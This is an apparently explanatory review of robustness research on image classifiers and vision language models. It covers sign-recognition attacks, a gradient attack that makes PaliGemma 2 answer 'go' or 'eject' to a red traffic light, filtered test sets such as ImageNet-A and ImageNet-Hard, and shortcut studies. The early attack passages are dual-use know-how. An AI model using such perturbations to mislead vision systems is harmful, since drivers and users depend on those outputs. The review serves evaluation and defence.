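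The study is small. Three failures in three drives are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level, though each drive gave the car many looks at the sign. A car moving at 5 miles per hour also has more time to recognise a sign than one at normal speed, which may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. The most important limitation is that they tested only attempts to hide signs, although their own analysis suggests that false signs would be more dangerous.

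Published success rates may be too high for other commercial services as well. Several papers reported that black-box attacks fool image classifiers more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that such attacks were less effective than claimed when tested directly on cloud image services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers measured success.

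### Models that take images and text

Many newer systems pass images to a vision language model, which answers questions about them in words. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, published in January 2026, describes a test of one such model, PaliGemma 2, whose parameters are public. The testers gave the model a photograph of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go, and it correctly answered "stop". They then kept the question fixed and used projected gradient descent to change the photograph's pixels, raising the score for "go" relative to "stop".

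After 4 steps, the first recorded point, the model still assigned "stop" about four times the probability of "go". By step 8 "go" was more likely, and after 20 steps it was more than 3,000 times as likely as "stop". The attack is the same as for a classifier, with each possible next word treated as a class, but the range of possible answers is wider. The testers also made the model reply "eject", which a program expecting only "stop" or "go" might not know how to handle.

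This is a white-box result for one picture and one question, and the model received the picture as a file. NVIDIA also tried changing only a small square, to imitate a sticker, and found that the attack needed pixel-perfect placement and was unlikely to work on a real object. Placement is less of an obstacle to attacks on software agents that read screenshots, because an attacker who buys a banner advertisement controls its pixels directly, without a camera in between.

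The parameters of most commercial vision language models are secret, so outsiders have to rely on attacks transferring from open models. Success on an open model does not prove that a commercial model would describe the same image wrongly. When an attack does transfer, the change to the image may be visible. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people checked images from such attacks for signs of tampering. If a commercial model fails at the perturbation budgets tested there, the error is real, but the changes to many of the images are noticeable.

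### Evidence of real attacks

All these attacks were experiments. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that criminals use adversarial examples, and argued that actual attackers rely on simpler tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. They presented this result in February 2023, so it doesn't cover later years. The database would also omit attacks that nobody noticed or that victims mistook for ordinary errors.

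Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. The researchers found that most of these pages differed from anything in the training data. They examined 100 of the evasive pages more closely and found tricks that had been in use for decades, but no sign that the attackers had computed gradients.

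The experts saw only pages that left the detector uncertain, which limits what the study can show. A perturbation just large enough to reach the boundary between two answers would leave the detector uncertain, so the page would be included. Many attacks on image classifiers instead make the classifier confidently wrong, and a page that did this to the detector would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

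They also offer an economic reason to expect few such attacks. Researchers usually judge a black-box attack by the number of queries it needs, but an attacker's time also costs money. In a 2021 contest to get past phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A commercial system can also have several layers of protection, some without any machine learning, so fooling one model may not be enough. This argument is strongest for crimes like phishing, where cheap methods still work, and weaker when no cheap method can defeat the target or the attacker cares little about cost.

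Lists of "real-world" attacks need checking for the same reason. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases mainly from a catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. In some, academics attacked working products without malicious intent. These cases show that the products had weaknesses, but they are not evidence that anyone has used them to do harm.

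A weakness can also be dangerous without an attacker. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes tests of systems that estimate distance by comparing pictures from two cameras. Repeated patterns, such as the stripes of a fence, can lead these systems to match the wrong parts of the two pictures. When researchers projected a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle, the system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger automatic braking. The error concerned distance rather than object recognition, and the tests took place in simulation and at a controlled site. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that such patterns also occur naturally, so a car could brake for no reason without any tampering.

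## Test sets made of photographs that a model gets wrong

Image classifiers can also fail on ordinary photographs that no attacker has altered. Such failures are uncommon in standard test sets, so some researchers build adversarially filtered datasets by searching a very large number of photographs and keeping only those that a chosen classifier gets wrong. This selection makes the dataset hard for that classifier, which complicates any comparison that includes it or a similar classifier.

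### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, were by their own account the first to build image test sets in this way. For ImageNet-A, they chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between two of them would be a serious mistake. Calling a Persian cat a candle says more about a classifier's faults than mixing up Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They also avoided classes that tend to appear together, such as "bee" and "honeycomb". For each class they then went through these steps:

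1. Download photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, using the labels and tags that users had given them.
2. Run two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph, and discard the photograph if either network classifies any crop correctly.
3. Discard it too if either network gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
4. Keep at most 15 photographs for any one confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, so that a few common mistakes do not dominate the set.
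5. Look through the rest by hand and keep clear photographs that show only one of the classes.

Both networks were trained on ImageNet. One was then trained further on only the 200 classes, while the other kept its 1,000 outputs and used only the 200 relevant scores.

For dragonflies, the search began with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. Filtering with the two networks left 8,925, or 11%. The limit on repeated confusions cut these to 1,452, so the networks had given the remaining dragonflies at least 97 different wrong labels. Hendrycks and colleagues picked 80 of the 1,452 by hand, about one in a thousand of the original photographs, though they say they could have picked hundreds more with more time. The final set has 7,500 images across all classes.

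A classifier's score on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't measure how often it mislabels dragonflies in general. The 11% isn't an ordinary error rate either, because giving each network ten chances lowers it and any wrong labels from users raise it.

After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described some recurring mistakes. Networks seemed to associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They also applied some visual concepts too broadly, for instance by labelling thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. In successive pictures of one swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Many of these mistakes look like shortcuts, but a photograph with snow in it differs from other photographs in many ways, so showing that the snow caused the error requires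 an experiment that changes only the background.

### Objects outside the known classes

A classifier should have low confidence when a picture shows none of the classes it was trained on. ImageNet-O, which Hendrycks and colleagues built alongside ImageNet-A, contains such pictures that classifiers label with high confidence.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" built the test set ImageNet-O from ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection that includes the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes. It removed those classes, kept images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of them, and selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. One shows a Tyrannosaurus, which resembles the standard class "triceratops" but doesn't belong to it. Earlier tests of this kind often used textures, scenes or synthetic blobs, which are much easier to tell from ImageNet photographs.

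The test mixes these 2,000 images with 10,000 ordinary photographs of known classes and ranks all 12,000 from the model's least confident answer to its most confident. A perfect ranking puts the 2,000 unknown objects first. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of unknown objects among the images ranked so far, averaged over the points where another unknown object appears. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about 16.7%, because one image in six shows an unknown object.

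A ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, so its confidence was useless for this task. The score is low partly because the set includes only images that a ResNet-50 confidently got wrong, but other networks did little better. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried several other ways of detecting unknown objects, and none helped much. The set is trivial for a model trained on ImageNet-22K, because the "unknown" objects are already familiar to it.

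### The first scores

For a fair start, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch instead of testing the two that had done the filtering. It got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right. Guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%, and ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, give results for 27 networks, including these:

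| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O score (chance: 16.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% | 15.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.15% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | 18.0% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |

Even DeiT-base, a vision transformer whose design differs considerably from that of the kind of network used to select the images, got nearly three-quarters of them wrong. Larger networks and newer designs helped much more than most of the special training methods that Hendrycks and colleagues tried. They took the low scores as a sign that classifiers share weaknesses, because photographs chosen to fool one network also fooled all the others.

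"Natural Adversarial Examples" estimates that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. However, this figure is for the graduate students who built the set and had memorised the list of classes. People who hadn't seen the list would probably do worse.

### The bend in the scores

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares the ImageNet-A scores of a large collection of classifiers with their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The relationship changes sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, however much they differ from one another. Among more accurate classifiers, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

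Filtering alone could produce such a bend. Suppose the same photographs are hard for all classifiers, so that a better classifier gets right everything a worse one does and a few more. If the classifier used as the filter gets 90 out of 100 photographs right, the other 10 become the test set.

- A classifier that gets 85 of the 100 right scores 0% on the test set.
- One that gets 92 right has solved 2 of the 10, and scores 20%.
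- One that gets 95 right scores 50%.

Each point above the filter's accuracy then adds 10 points on the filtered set. If the filter leaves 11% of the photographs, as it did with the dragonflies, each point adds about 9. That is close to what Taori and colleagues observed, although the calculation ignores the hand selection and the photographs' different sources.

If classifiers made unrelated mistakes, one with 85% accuracy would also get about 85% of the filtered photographs right. AlexNet and ResNet-18 score near zero, so Hendrycks and colleagues are right that classifiers share errors. But a weak classifier is expected to fail on photographs that a stronger one gets wrong. The more important result is that accuracy rises quickly with better classifiers, which suggests that much of the difficulty depended on the ability of one 2015-era design.

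Taori and colleagues point to the same pattern in language research. SWAG is a filtered set of questions about everyday situations. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. They conclude that filtering does not necessarily create a harder distribution shift, because the filtered set may be hard only for the kind of model that existed at the time.

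ImageNet-A has remained useful for longer than SWAG, but models trained on captioned pictures from the internet have made large gains on it. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, reported that CLIP scored 71.28% on ImageNet-A. In April 2025, Bolya, Huang and colleagues, in *Perception Encoder*, reported an average of 86.6% over ImageNet and five other sets, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, a set of deliberately varied photographs. That average could hide a low score on one set. Bolya and colleagues also compared their training recipe with CLIP's at three model sizes, and found that theirs gained distinctly more from added size on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Both sets could therefore still distinguish good models from better ones in 2025.

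Researchers still use ImageNet-A. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a paper on making image-and-text models more resistant to adversarial perturbations, uses it as a test set. If people really score about 90%, CLIP was already less than 20 points behind them in 2023, so ImageNet-A is probably more useful now for ranking middling models than for ranking the best.

### Small objects in the middle of the frame

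Some photographs in ImageNet-A are hard because the object is small. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged each photograph and cut out the centre before classifying it, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from below 1% to 14.58%. The filter had not excluded such photographs, because ten-crop testing moves the frame around the picture without enlarging the object.

The photographs in ImageNet-A were selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, so almost any change might raise that network's score. A different training run alone added about 2 points. But zooming to the centre also raised the score of a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, from 9.64% to 24.69%, a gain similar to the ResNet-50's, even though ViT-B/32 was not used to select the photographs. Better framing must therefore explain most of the gain. Better scores on ImageNet-A may come partly from coping with small, central objects, although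 the set was meant to test recognition in difficult scenes. CLIP, unlike the networks trained on ImageNet, gained nothing from zooming.

Taesiri and colleagues then tried 324 framings of each photograph, combining 36 sizes with 9 positions, and counted the photograph as solved if any framing gave the right label. By this count, CLIP solves 98.45% of ImageNet-A. The figure means little, because 324 tries are enough for a program to guess all 200 classes in turn and score 100%. With only 36 guesses, that program would score 18%, while with the 36 most useful framings ResNet-50 scores 55.68% and CLIP 97.16%. These results are more informative, but they still depend on knowing the right answer in order to choose the framing.

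CLIP could solve most pictures in the existing sets in this way, so Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from images in several ImageNet variants that CLIP got wrong in all 324 framings. The set includes sketches, artistic renditions and pictures with added fog or noise, as well as unedited photographs. The search found 13,925 images, and manual checks reduced them to 10,980.

### What happens to the filter itself

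Taesiri and colleagues tested the same classifiers on several sets, which makes the effect of the filter easy to see. The filter was ResNet-50 for ImageNet-A and CLIP ViT-L/14 for ImageNet-Hard, while ObjectNet had no filter.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 14.23% | 1.75% | 7.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 36.18% | 0.21% | 14.74% |
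| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 30.89% | 9.64% | 18.52% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 66.32% | 71.28% | 1.86% |

In each filtered set, the classifier used as the filter scores lowest, below even AlexNet, a network from 2012. CLIP leads by more than 60 points on ImageNet-A and trails by more than 5 on ImageNet-Hard. Neither result reasonably measures how good CLIP is compared with the others.

Models related to the filter also scored poorly on ImageNet-Hard. A version of CLIP that takes larger images scored 2.02%. Taesiri and colleagues also tested 68 models from OpenCLIP, an open project that trains models of the same type, and all of them scored below 16%, less than the ordinary ViT-B/32. The highest score, 39.00%, went to EfficientNet-L2, which takes images of 800 by 800 pixels and scores 88.40% on ImageNet. Its lead may come from the finer detail in its input, but it also belongs to a different model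 family from the filter, and the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

The most systematic study of this problem comes from language research and uses an automatic method called AFLite. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it to remove examples that a model can answer from accidental patterns in the data. Earlier filtering methods had to retrain a large model in every round, which was very expensive. AFLite uses the large model only once, to convert each example into a list of numbers, and then works with small classifiers:

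1. Split the examples at random into two parts. Train a small classifier on the number lists of one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
2. Repeat this many times with new splits.
3. For each example, calculate the share of predictions that were correct. If 56 of 64 were, the share is 0.875.
4. Remove the examples with the highest shares, provided that they exceed a threshold such as 0.75.
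5. Start again with what is left, and stop when a round removes few examples.

AFLite removes examples that are easy to predict, without anyone having to specify in advance which accidental pattern made them easy. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) presents this as its main advantage over methods that target only known biases. AFLite is also less extreme than the filtering used to build ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that filtering in language research removes the easiest examples, whereas they kept only the hardest and ignored those of medium difficulty.

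In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite to four sets of English-language questions. They used each of 18 models in turn as the filter and tested all 18 on every filtered set to isolate the effect of the filter.

Stronger filters generally made the questions harder for all the models. On one set, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80 and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, which is not far above chance. The models' ranking also changed from filter to filter, even when Phang and colleagues left out the cases in which a model was tested on questions it had been used to filter. When all the scores lie between 35 and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places in the ranking.

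Models did particularly badly on test sets filtered by a model with the same design and initial training. Nearly all fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. The tested and filtering models had separate final training, so the disadvantage must come from their shared design and initial training. This matches the poor results of models related to CLIP on ImageNet-Hard.

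The same bias seems to appear when people write the questions. Writers for the ANLI set saw immediately whether a model had answered correctly, and had an incentive to write questions it would get wrong. RoBERTa-large, the model they worked against in two of the three rounds, scored well below chance on the questions from those rounds. Phang and colleagues are cautious about this result because few such sets exist.

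They don't reject filtering, but they recommend testing many models and never judging a set's difficulty by the score of the model used to filter it. Combining several different filters might spread the disadvantage more evenly across models, but it would take more work and would still select for images with doubtful labels.

### Wrong labels and crowded pictures

If a photograph has the wrong label, a classifier that recognises it correctly appears to have made a mistake, so a filter that keeps the classifier's mistakes will keep the photograph. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs have wrong labels, and that a classifier gets 10% of the other 9,900 wrong. The filtered set contains 990 real errors and 100 false ones, so the share of wrong labels has risen from 1% to 9%. A better classifier raises the share further. If it gets only 2% of the 9,900 wrong, the set contains 198 real errors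 and the same 100 false ones, and the share is 34%.

Phang and colleagues found signs of this in two of their language datasets, where five people had labelled each example. The stronger the filter, the less these people had agreed about the examples that remained. Disagreement can mean that a label is wrong, but it can also mean that the example is ambiguous or difficult. Whatever the reason, when people disagree, majority vote is a poor way to judge whether a model's answer is right.

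ImageNet-Hard shows how much checking a filtered image set can need. One of its makers looked at every image and flagged 3,133 as doubtful. Students then voted on these, and the team removed 2,280 of them. The team also removed 370 images from classes that are inherently hard to tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are still wrong. A perfect classifier might therefore score only about 85%, and some of the errors counted against EfficientNet-L2 are due to wrong labels. A language model classified 39.4% of EfficientNet-L2's errors as confusions between related things, such as a bucket and a barrel.

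Pictures with several objects cause a similar problem. If a photograph shows a dog beside a bicycle and its only label is "bicycle", the answer "dog" counts as an error although it is true. Standard ImageNet has many such pictures, and an automatic filter that keeps misclassified pictures would collect them. Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate students memorise the classes so that they could recognise a second one anywhere in the frame. The selection took several months and, in the last step of the dragonfly example, reduced 1,452 candidates to 80. It makes ImageNet-A more trustworthy than an automatic filter would have, but it also makes the dataset depend on the students' judgement of what a clear picture is.

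### Varying the photographs instead of selecting them

ObjectNet was built without selecting photographs that a model gets wrong. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* describes it as 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual arrangements, with varied camera angles, poses and backgrounds. It has 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet, so an ordinary ImageNet classifier can be tested only on those.

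No classifier was used to choose the photographs in ObjectNet, so none starts at a disadvantage. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on ObjectNet along a single line without a bend (r² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). Early classifiers lost less accuracy on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-A, but later ones regained it more slowly. Accuracy has still risen substantially. ResNet-50 scores 36.18% in the tests by Taesiri and colleagues, and a version of the encoder built by Bolya and colleagues reached 87.1% in 2025.

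Taori and colleagues mention a critic who found doubtful labels in ObjectNet, although accuracy still dropped a lot after he allowed for them. Taesiri and colleagues found that its objects, like those in ImageNet-A, are mostly in the centre of the picture. When they zoomed in on other parts, accuracy fell by up to 23 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for most of the sets they examined. They attribute this to the tall, narrow shape of smartphone pictures. They also argue that clutter around the objects is a major cause of errors, so a classifier with a low score may still be able to recognise a chair lying on its side. Because angle, pose and background all vary together, the total score does not show which of them caused the errors.

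### Pictures with questions

Models that answer questions about pictures can fail by using only the question, which classifiers cannot do. For example, a model can answer "yellow" when asked what colour a banana is, without using the picture. A test set of difficult photographs would not reveal this failure if the answers were easy to guess from the questions.

*NaturalBench* (2024) pairs every question with two photographs that require different answers. A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer both times, so it must be wrong at least once, and it scores zero if only pairs with two correct answers count. People checked the set's 10,000 examples, which were generated from existing collections of captioned pictures with the help of CLIP and ChatGPT.

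People got more than 90% right, and the 55 models did far worse. Even leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, were 50 to 70% behind people. Many models often gave the same answer whichever photograph they saw. These results date from October 2024, and newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, but the pairing would work equally well with any later model because it doesn't depend on one particular model's mistakes.

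## Edited images that isolate a shortcut

Hendrycks and colleagues' filtered test set shows that classifiers fail on certain photographs, but not why. To find the cause of an error, researchers change one cue in an image and keep the rest the same. If a classifier recognises a dog on grass but not the same dog pasted onto water, either the water or the pasting caused the error. Researchers can tell which by also pasting the dog onto different grass.

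### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how backgrounds affect classification, using ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They used a program to cut out each object, then pasted it onto the background of another photograph. In one version of the test set, the new background came from a photograph of the same class, and in another it came from a random class, so it gave no information about the right answer. Both versions have the rough edges that pasting leaves, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

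This difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained each way. Random guessing would give 11% accuracy.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
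| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background without the object | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The first network loses 19.9 points when the background is misleading, but it loses 13.9 points even when the background comes from the right class. Most of the drop therefore comes from the editing or from the loss of the original scene. Without the same-class version, the whole drop would seem to come from misleading backgrounds.

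The two networks have the same design and almost the same accuracy on unaltered photographs, yet the second depends on the background's class more than twice as much (14.3 points versus 6.0). Xiao and colleagues found that training with finer classes narrowed the difference by only 2.3 points and that adding more photographs of the same classes hardly changed it, so the cause remains unknown.

"Noise or Signal" reports that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a classifier answer with the background's class. Like an attack's success rate, this figure comes from a search for the worst case. The paper also reports that a classifier needed the background for about 35% of images, meaning that it classified the original photograph correctly but failed when the object was placed on a random background. This count has no control in which the object is placed on a different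 background from its own class, so damage from the editing probably inflates it.

Using the background can help with recognition, and people do it too, for example when an object is blurred. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images of objects with random backgrounds. It scored 17.3 points higher on such images than a normally trained network, but it was less accurate on unaltered photographs.

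### Shape against texture

Networks do much worse than people on silhouettes and outline drawings, which have no texture. But they often do badly on any picture that looks unlike their training photographs, so this doesn't show that they need texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, avoided this problem by giving one object's shape the texture of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an "Indian elephant", with 63.9% confidence.

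They made 1,280 such images from 16 classes, using only objects and textures that all four networks in the test had classified correctly on their own. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of the 16 classes. The result is a score called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

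The shape-bias score ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture, so a network with 2 shape answers, 8 texture answers and 90 others scores 20%, the same as one with 20 shape answers and 80 texture answers. This matters because, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. The score also doesn't measure mistakes. An answer based on an elephant's skin isn't clearly wrong, because skin is part of the elephant, whereas snow is only the background to a shovel. The experimenters also told participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

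The preference for texture seems to come largely from the training photographs. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, so small details are often enough to narrow down the class. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the class. The patch network's score fell to 10.0% when they trained and tested it on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, but its accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training.

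Later work found problems with the test images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which style transfer copied outlines as well as texture from the "texture" picture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the area around the object raises ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on repainted images does, so the score depends partly on how much of the picture the texture covers. However, in a smaller test of the same kind, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks still favoured texture, while networks trained with guidance from language moved towards shape.

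### A watermark on cartons

Many of the carton photographs in ImageNet's training set have a Chinese watermark across the middle, usually naming a carton factory or a contact there. The carton photographs in the standard test set have no such watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of them. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced ImageNet-W, which adds a similar transparent watermark to every test photograph. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", so the networks had not seen this exact wording on cartons.

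The watermark raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 40 points, to 88%, but lowered its accuracy over all classes from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across all the models tested, accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7 points and overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points.

The rise is better evidence of a shortcut than the fall, because text over a picture would normally make the object harder to recognise. The fall could have several causes. The ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points over the whole test set, so other kinds of error must account for much of the fall, unless many of the wrong "carton" answers had low confidence. The text may hide useful details and may count as evidence for other classes. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that Chinese watermarks affect many ImageNet classes besides cartons, in every network it studied.

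### Reducing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures, to study two shortcuts at once. A network has to tell city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In one of the methods they tested, the experimenter labels a shortcut and discards training pictures until that shortcut no longer predicts the type of car. The table shows how many points of accuracy a network loses when only the background or only the object is misleading.

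| Training | Accuracy on the usual mix | Loss with a misleading background | Loss with a misleading object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Balanced for background | 92.6% | none | 36.4 |
| Balanced for the second object | 93.1% | 60.2 | none |
| Balanced for both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 |

When the background no longer predicts the answer but the second object still does, the network relies more on the second object. Balancing both cues solves this but leaves few training pictures, which probably explains the low accuracy in the last row. Another method that used both sets of labels kept 89.0% accuracy and lost at most 2.2 points to either cue, but people rarely have labels for every shortcut outside an experiment.

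The evidence for this effect is weaker on ImageNet. Retraining a ResNet-50's last layer on repainted images reduced its dependence on texture, but the watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, so the six-point difference is three photographs. The background difference on Xiao and colleagues' images also grew, from 5.2 to 5.7 points.

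*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) gives firmer support, with results averaged over five training runs. Its composite pictures show birds with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Training against the background shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training against the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%.

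### How much of ImageNet-A is the background?

ImageNet-A photographs often have small objects and cluttered or unusual backgrounds. To measure how much this matters, Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in each photograph, then cut away everything outside the box. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows the share of each network's errors that disappeared after this change.

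| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0% | 25.2% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | 29.4% | 26% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% | 31% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% | 18% |

Cropping removes the background but also enlarges the object, because the network rescales every picture to a standard size. When Li and colleagues kept the object's size roughly constant, ResNet-50 reached 16.9%, so about a third of its gain came from enlargement. The volunteers also knew the correct label, so their boxes singled out the object to be classified. When a detection program chose the regions instead, EfficientNet-B7 rose only to 45.7%.

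*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports a much smaller effect. Showing a ResNet-50 only the foreground of ImageNet-A photographs raised its accuracy by 2.8%. This may understate the background's effect, since cutting out an object can itself make it harder to recognise, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. The 16.9% figure may overstate it, because ResNet-50 was used to select the images in ImageNet-A. The background alone therefore explains between a few percent and a sixth of ResNet-50's errors. Background and object size together explain roughly a fifth to a third of the errors of the networks in the table.

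Li and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that most influenced ResNeXt-50's answers on 100 of the photographs. For about 70% of its errors, the region behind the wrong answer did not overlap the object. Cropping corrected only 26% of this network's errors on the full set, a smaller share than the heat maps would have suggested. A network can respond to the background and still fail to recognise the object after the background is removed.

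Most of the remaining difficulty seems to come from the objects themselves, which may be partly hidden or seen from an odd angle. Li and colleagues made a second set of 3,286 closely framed images, leaving out very small objects and those that ResNet-50 could recognise after cropping. Two people who had practised identifying the classes scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 of these images. The best network scored 49.6% on the full set.

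### Shortcuts in other training sets

The shortcuts a network learns depend on the photographs it was trained on. The watermark predicts "carton" because so many carton photographs in ImageNet's training set have one. A network trained on different photographs might ignore the watermark and rely on some other cue, so a high score on tests built around ImageNet's shortcuts could mean only that the network had learned different shortcuts.

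CLIP shares some of ImageNet's shortcuts. In Li, Evtimov and colleagues' tests, the watermark lowered the overall accuracy of three CLIP models by less than 5 points but raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures used to train some CLIP models, also contains cartons with watermarks. Further training can add shortcuts. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) kept CLIP's image network fixed and trained only a final layer on ImageNet. The model's accuracy on photographs without the usual spurious cues then dropped significantly, relative to the accuracy expected from its results on photographs with those cues.

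Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for shortcuts that CLIP had learned. They collected unedited photographs of animals, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and ran one CLIP model on them. For each animal whose recognition varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, they kept the photographs with the easiest and hardest backgrounds. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. The resulting test set, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal and about 13,100 photographs.

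| Model and training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION (used to select the photographs) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, more strictly filtered web data | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered pictures generally lost less accuracy, while training on more unfiltered pictures did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks trained on ImageNet are more robust to these shortcuts than CLIP is. But the photographs were selected with a CLIP model, which puts related models at a disadvantage, as in ImageNet-Hard. The ImageNet networks also lost a good deal of accuracy, so either they share the shortcuts or the "hard" photographs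 are harder for other reasons.

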